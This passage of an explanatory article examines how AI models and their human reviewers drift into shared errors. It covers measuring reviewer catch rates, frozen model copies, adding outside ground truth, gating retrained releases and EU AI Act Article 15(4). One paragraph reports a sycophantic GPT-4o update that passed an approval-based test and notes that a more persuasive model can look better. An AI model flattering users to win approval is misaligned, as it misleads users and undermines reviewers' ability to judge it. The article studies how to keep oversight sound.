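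Even a comparison over time can mislead. The screeners' average hit rate rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some planted threats look artificial, which could undermine the test. Reviewers of AI drafts might similarly learn to spot planted errors by their style and miss the model's own errors.

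The airport data also lack a usable false alarm rate. A screener who flagged every bag would have a perfect hit rate, so a company also needs to measure how often reviewers reject correct outputs, as Dong and colleagues did.

### Checks that use real cases

Planted errors cover only the mistakes that someone thought to plant, but a second review of real cases can find others. Suppose reviewers who saw the AI's answers corrected 40 errors in a sample. A second group decides the same cases without seeing the AI's answers or the first group's decisions. They find 24 of those 40 errors, or 60%, and another 36 that the first group had approved. If they also found 60% of all the errors the first group approved, then the first group approved 60 errors and caught 40 out of 100.

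This calculation again assumes that the two groups miss errors independently. If the second group shares the first group's blind spot and finds only 12 of the 60 approved errors, the calculation gives 20 missed errors and a catch rate of 67%. That could happen if the second group had picked up the AI's bias by working with it earlier, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did. People who have never worked with the model would make better second reviewers.

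Reviewing old cases again separates a change in the reviewers from a change in the model. If reviewers objected to 8% of a random sample of drafts two years ago and object to 5% of the same drafts today, the drafts can't explain the drop. The sample should include drafts that reviewers approved the first time. If it contained only drafts they had objected to, a reviewer who has always caught a random 70% of errors would catch only 70% of the errors they caught before, which could look like a decline. A fall in objections doesn't prove that standards have slipped, since company policy may have changed or the earlier reviewers may have been too strict.

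Later events, such as complaints, successful appeals and software failures, can without extra review expose errors that reviewers approved. But as with clinical outcomes, the model may have influenced these events, and they may come after the next model has trained on those errors.

A fixed test set with independent ground truth measures the model without involving reviewers. By the same formula as before, about 75 cases would usually be enough to distinguish a model that is wrong 5% of the time from one that is wrong 20% of the time, the two versions of this year in the first table. Slow drift takes far more cases to detect, about 8,000 for a rise from 5% to 6%, though fewer if both versions of the model answer the same questions. Reviewers can take the test too, which shows whether their catch rate has changed along with the model.

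The reference scores in the study of teaching videos were not independent, because the researcher who set them had read the AI's comments. The AI's average error was 0.55 points against those scores and 0.85 against the experts' blind ratings. Some of the gap may come from the researcher correcting the experts' mistakes, but the scores alone can't show how much. A test set also goes out of date as the work changes, and it loses its value if its questions get into the training data.

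### When is the model's disagreement evidence?

A model can reveal a decline in its reviewers' skill only if it retains something they have lost. A model that keeps training on their latest decisions loses it too, and the reviewers and model can come to agree on a wrong answer. A frozen copy of an earlier version, trained when the reviewers were more skilled, is more useful for detecting the decline.

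Suppose reviewers approve 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. The frozen copy flags 60% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones, which is 120 wrong outputs and 490 right ones. About 20% of the flagged outputs are wrong, ten times the rate among all approved outputs, so checking those first saves a lot of work. If the copy has the same blind spot as the reviewers, it flags only 5% of the wrong outputs. Then 2% of the flagged outputs are wrong, the same rate as among outputs picked at random.

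If the old copy of the model starts to disagree with reviewers more often, that is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the reviewers have become less skilled. The kinds of case may have changed, and the reviewers may have adapted correctly while the copy went out of date. Testing the copy on cases whose correct answers were established independently would help show which is wrong.

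Shared mistakes can also be evidence of drift. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) describes earlier research that detected copying between websites from the false values they had in common. Independent sources often agree on a true value but rarely on the same false one when many false values are possible. A company could therefore take the errors that later checks confirm and count how often several reviewers gave the same wrong figure as the model. This works poorly for yes-or-no decisions, which have only one possible wrong answer.

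A specific objection can be worth checking even when every reviewer disagrees with it. In one of the teaching videos, the narrator said that cells copy their DNA during prophase I, an early stage of the cell division called meiosis. The AI pointed out that copying happens earlier, in interphase. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one had said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Dong and colleagues count 16 cases in which the reference score was at least 0.8 points from the experts' average, in the direction of the AI's score. They treat this as an upper limit on how often the AI noticed something the experts had missed, since some cases may reflect disagreement among the experts.

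The objection about meiosis was useful because anyone could check it in a biology textbook written independently of both the AI and the experts. If a model flags a reply to a customer as cold, no such reference exists, and the company has to rely on people who may have grown used to the model's tone.

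## What keeps the training signal tied to the truth?

A developer who detects that a model and its reviewers have drifted together still has to correct the drift. The developer can reduce the model's influence on the reviewers, reduce the reviewers' influence on the model, or add correct answers from outside. The earlier example of a model and a verifier that move toward each other shows what each option achieves. The truth is 0, the model starts at 5 and the reviewers start at 1. In each round, the model moves halfway toward the reviewers (a = 0.5) and the reviewers move a tenth of the way toward the model (b = 0.1), so they meet at 1.67.

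If the reviewers stop learning from the model, b is zero and the model ends up at 1, the reviewers' original error. If the developer stops training on reviews, a is zero, the model stays at 5, and reviewers who keep reading its drafts drift toward 5. Cutting either link stops errors from spreading through that link, but some error remains in both cases.

### How much outside truth is enough?

Suppose the developer also trains on independent ground truth, such as biopsy results, and this moves the model a further share g of the way to the truth in each round:

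new x = x + a(v − x) − gx

The reviewers' rule stays the same. Any g above zero eventually brings both the model and the reviewers to the truth, as long as it isn't so large that the model overshoots. The table shows the model's error. In the last column, the developer gives the correct answers to the reviewers instead, and they move 5% of the way to the truth each round.

| Round | No outside truth | Model learns it, g = 0.05 | Model learns it, g = 0.2 | Reviewers learn it, 5% |
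|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 1.67 | 1.02 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 1.67 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

After the first few rounds, the shared error takes about 89 rounds to halve at g = 0.05 and about 26 at g = 0.2. It shrinks slowly because the truth reaches the reviewers only through the model, while they keep pulling the model back. Each round removes roughly bg/(a + b + g) of the shared error, which is under 1% at g = 0.05.

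When the reviewers learn the correct answers directly, the error halves about every 17 rounds. This is five times as fast as when the model gets the same pull toward the correct answers, because in this example the reviewers influence the model five times as strongly as it influences them. Real reviewers may learn from feedback more slowly. But a hospital that adds a biopsy result to its training data could also send it to the radiologist who read the scan, with little extra work.

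If the reviewers never learn, b is zero and their bias remains. The model's bias settles at a/(a + g) of theirs, which is 0.91 at g = 0.05 and 0.71 at g = 0.2. For the model to end up with half the reviewers' bias, the truth would have to pull it as strongly as the reviewers do. More reviews don't help. In a 60-round simulation by Yi and colleagues, the model still converged on the verifier's mistaken belief even though the number of accepted examples grew from 100 to 5,500.

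Training also needs a continuing supply of outside truth. If the developer fully corrected the model once but left the reviewers at 1, the model and reviewers would meet at 0.83. Yi and colleagues explain that with repeated retraining, the original real data loses influence and the verifier gains it. Keeping the original data in every training set slows this shift, but only while that data still describes the current work.

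A single value of g hides large differences between kinds of case. Later tests can't check what a scan report emphasizes, so g is close to zero for emphasis, however many biopsy results the developer collects.

### Which reviews should enter the training data?

When few answers can be independently confirmed, the developer can be more selective about which reviews it trains on. Sühr and colleagues advise companies to have outside experts confirm diagnoses or to follow up patients, and at a minimum to train only on decisions they have good reason to trust. This advice follows from their theory, and they did not test it. How a company decides what to trust matters, because if it trusts only the cases where reviewer and AI agree, it keeps every error the reviewer copied from the AI and discards the reviewer's corrections.

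The reviewer records an answer before seeing the AI's, and only that first answer enters training, which prevents direct copying. In the mammography study by Taib and colleagues, the unaided readings would have given a model mostly correct labels for the cancers the software missed, while the assisted readings would have given it mostly wrong ones. The protection is incomplete, because Glickman and Sharot found that people's first answers also shifted toward those of a biased network. No published trial appears to have compared a model retrained on first answers with one retrained on assisted answers.

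Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the AI's would remove much of the AI's benefit if done on every case, so a company might do it for a random 1%. Mixing those unaided labels with the rest at equal weight would achieve very little. In the earlier example of chest X-rays, clinicians recorded the wrong diagnosis for 60% of the images with the AI's help and for 30% without it. The right diagnosis becomes the most common label only if more than a third of the labels are unaided. With a 1% sample, each unaided label would need about 50 times the weight of an assisted one, and the result would depend heavily on a few people's judgements.

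The sample is more useful for finding where the assisted labels go wrong. If 70 of 100 labels from unaided clinicians are "heart failure" but only 40 of 100 assisted ones are, the developer knows which kind of image needs checking and can leave out the assisted labels for it. The sample must be random, because reviewers who choose which cases to do unaided may choose the easy ones. The closest evidence on how large the sample should be is a simulation by Xie and Zhang, in which five human labels for every 100 from the model were often too few to stop the drift. No company seems to have published results from using such a sample.

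**Records of what the reviewer saw.** A developer can apply most of these rules only if it knows whether the AI's answer was on the screen when the reviewer decided. Airbnb's pilot is the only deployment with measured results that comes close to recording this. Compared with training on staff preferences alone, training only on cases where staff had also adopted the reply improved document citation but made replies somewhat less helpful. The pilot did not test whether this filter removes mistakes that staff share with the model. Such records are probably better used to select training data than given to the model as an input. When Vaid and colleagues marked patients whose care a prediction had changed, the retrained models relied too much on the mark.

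A developer can weight each reviewer's approvals by that reviewer's tested catch rate, the share of wrong outputs they reject. A reviewer with catch rate c who never rejects a correct output is 1/(1 − c) times as likely to approve a correct output as a wrong one. That ratio is 5 at a catch rate of 80%, 1.7 at 40%, and 1 at zero, where an approval carries no information. If the developer combines evidence by adding the logarithms of these ratios, an approval from the 80% reviewer counts about three times as much as one from the 40% reviewer. Corrections can keep their full weight as long as the reviewer rarely makes good output worse.

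Catch rates have to be measured separately for each kind of case, since a reviewer who catches 80% of errors overall may catch none of one rare kind. Planted errors can be used to measure them, but even a rough comparison takes about 80 errors per reviewer, so testing every kind of case would be slow. Noise-tolerant methods such as Chowdhury's adjust for estimated error rates, but no published trial appears to have weighted workplace reviews by tested catch rates.

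Approvals without comment can be left out of the training data, since they may follow a careful reading or none at all. This removes most overlooked errors, but also most of the data. At the software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues followed, only 21% of pull requests received a written comment from a person, so this rule would discard the other 79%. The remaining data is also unrepresentative. If the model trains only on drafts that needed correcting, and the corrections usually add a warning, it may learn to add warnings everywhere.

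Training on pairs of draft and correction already applies this rule, since the model learns nothing from an unchanged draft. But the Airbnb result suggests that approval is informative, at least when staff give a reason. One compromise would be to train on silent approvals only for kinds of case where a second, unaided reviewer has checked a random sample and found few errors. No trial seems to have compared these options.

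Work done without the AI also gives reviewers practice, which could improve the labels they later produce with its help. If reviewers follow the model closely, most of the gain would appear only after repeated retraining, as does most of the harm from lost skill. The practice cases should have known answers, because practice without them might do nothing or might reinforce a bias the reviewer has picked up from the model. No one has tested whether practice improves the labels in a real workplace.

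### Holding back a retrained model

A developer can also retrain less often, but on its own this can make matters worse, because it gives reviewers more time to absorb the model's errors. In the example with g = 0.05, suppose the developer reduces both pulls on the model to a fifth of their strength, so that a is 0.1 and g is 0.01, while the reviewers change as fast as before. The shared error then halves every 142 rounds instead of every 89.

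Waiting helps if it lets more true outcomes come in. If a falls to 0.1 but g stays at 0.05, the error halves about every 31 rounds. The model is worse than without the wait for about the first 30 rounds, because the reviewers pick up more of its initial error, but it is better after that. A mammography developer could delay "normal" labels until the patient's next screening and use biopsy results as they come in. The delay would also make the model less able to adapt to new scanners or patients.

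Gating is a different approach: the developer retrains as often as it likes but releases a new version only if it passes a test. The test needs cases whose answers are independent of the reviewers. Suppose both versions answer the same n cases, the old version alone is right on L of them, and the new version alone is right on G. The developer holds the new version back unless

(L − G + 1.64√(L + G))/n

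is below the largest rise in error it would accept. The square root allows for chance, so that a version whose error has risen by exactly that limit passes only about one time in 20.

Suppose the limit is 0.5 percentage points. With 2,000 test cases, 30 losses and 40 gains, the formula gives 0.19 points, and the new version passes. With 500 cases, 8 losses and 10 gains, it gives 1.0 point. The developer holds that version back even though it did slightly better than the old one, because a test that small can't rule out a real decline.

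Three additions make the rule harder to defeat by accident. Ten releases that are each 0.4 points worse would add up to a 4-point decline, so each new version should also be compared with the best earlier one. Rare but dangerous kinds of case need their own tests, since poor results on them may barely change the overall score. The developer also needs fresh cases from time to time, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If it submitted 20 versions whose error had risen by exactly the limit, and their results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed.

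A gate that relies on approval would not work. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o passed a test with a small group of users because they liked it. A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends canary deployment, which means releasing a new version to a small share of users and watching for problems. This can reveal crashes and obvious faults, but if the company watches approval rates, a more persuasive model will look like a better one.

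For cases without known answers, AESIA suggests estimating a model's accuracy from its own confidence. This method is unsuitable here too, because a model that has learned a mistake its reviewers share may be confident about it. The guide gives no results for either technique, and no published study appears to compare gated and ungated retraining on reviewed work.

### Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act

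The European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops directly, but only in systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. AI that drafts customer-service replies or suggests code would usually fall outside that class.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to remove the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or keep it as small as they can, and to address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". A reviewer's label that copies the AI's answer fits this description reasonably well, because the AI's output has influenced the data for its next version. But the article doesn't specify which measures are appropriate or mention reviewers or their skill.

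It is also unclear which systems "continue to learn". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the provision as covering only online learning, in which a model changes while in use. They suggest that loops in systems retrained offline may instead fall under Article 15(1), which requires consistent performance throughout a system's life. AESIA takes a broader view and recommends the same measures for systems that are retrained periodically. The difference matters a great deal here because most of the loops in question involve periodic retraining. Neither reading binds a court, but the broader one fits the risk better, because a copied label does the same damage whether the model learns from it at once or three months later.

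AESIA's own example shows how a developer could follow the guidance and still have this feedback loop. In the example, an AI system helps police identify false crime reports. When officers find that it has classified a report wrongly, they record the right answer, and the developer adds it to later training data. Errors that officers don't notice are never corrected this way. If officers came to trust the system more, they would correct it less, and it might appear to be improving.

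The provision does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the core requirements as unchanged.

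Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If regulators decide that routine retraining is not a significant design change, an older private system could keep learning from its reviewers' decisions indefinitely without having to meet Article 15(4).

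Standards could define what counts as appropriate mitigation, but the relevant ones are unfinished. In December 2025, AESIA expected part 2 of a draft European standard, prEN 18229, to cover accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a summary from Luxembourg's standards body, listed part 2 as covering transparency and listed no part on accuracy or robustness. DIN, the German standards body, has since listed both as new projects that began on 4 August 2026, with accuracy as part 4 in its *AI trustworthiness framework* and robustness as part 5.

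The Commission has also published the reference to the Act's first harmonised standard. Developers who follow the standard are presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers, which is quality management under Article 17 (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). The standard creates no presumption for Article 15, which contains the provision on feedback loops, so developers still have to work out what that provision requires.

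### Is the cheap data worth keeping?

One objection to these measures is that they give up the advantage of having reviewers produce training data during work they would do anyway, which let Airbnb update its models much faster. Independent answers take extra work, and some arrive late.

The measures differ greatly in how much time they take. Suppose reviewers check 100,000 drafts a year at 3 minutes each, which takes 5,000 hours, and approve 96% of them without comment. Suppose also that a reviewer needs 10 minutes to do a case unaided, and a specialist needs 30 minutes to establish an independent answer.

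| Measure | Extra hours a year | Compared with review time | Reviews lost to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided answer before every draft | 16,700 | 333% | None |
| Unaided answer for a random 1% | 170 | 3% | None |
| Independent answers for 1,000 cases | 500 | 10% | None |
| Leaving out silent acceptance | None | 0% | 96% |

The objection is strong against discarding all silent approvals and against requiring an unaided answer for every draft, which would take longer than doing all the work without the AI. It is much weaker against the two measures that use a sample, because the company keeps its cheap data and pays a little more to find out which parts are reliable.

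The value of labels from quick reviews depends on whether their errors are random or shared among reviewers. If 10% are wrong at random, 1.6 of them provide about as much information as one error-free label. A reviewer can check ten drafts in the half-hour a specialist needs to produce one independent answer, so the reviews provide about six times as much information in the same time. But if reviewers accept the same wrong answer 60% of the time on some kind of case, more reviews will only make the model more certain of that answer. A few independent answers on such cases are more useful than all the reviews.

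Yi and colleagues found early gains even with a slightly biased verifier, so a company with a new product might reasonably train on ordinary reviews at first and spend more on independent answers as the model approaches its reviewers' level. Where no independent answer exists, as in judging the tone of a reply, the company could spend that money on reviewers who have never worked with the model.
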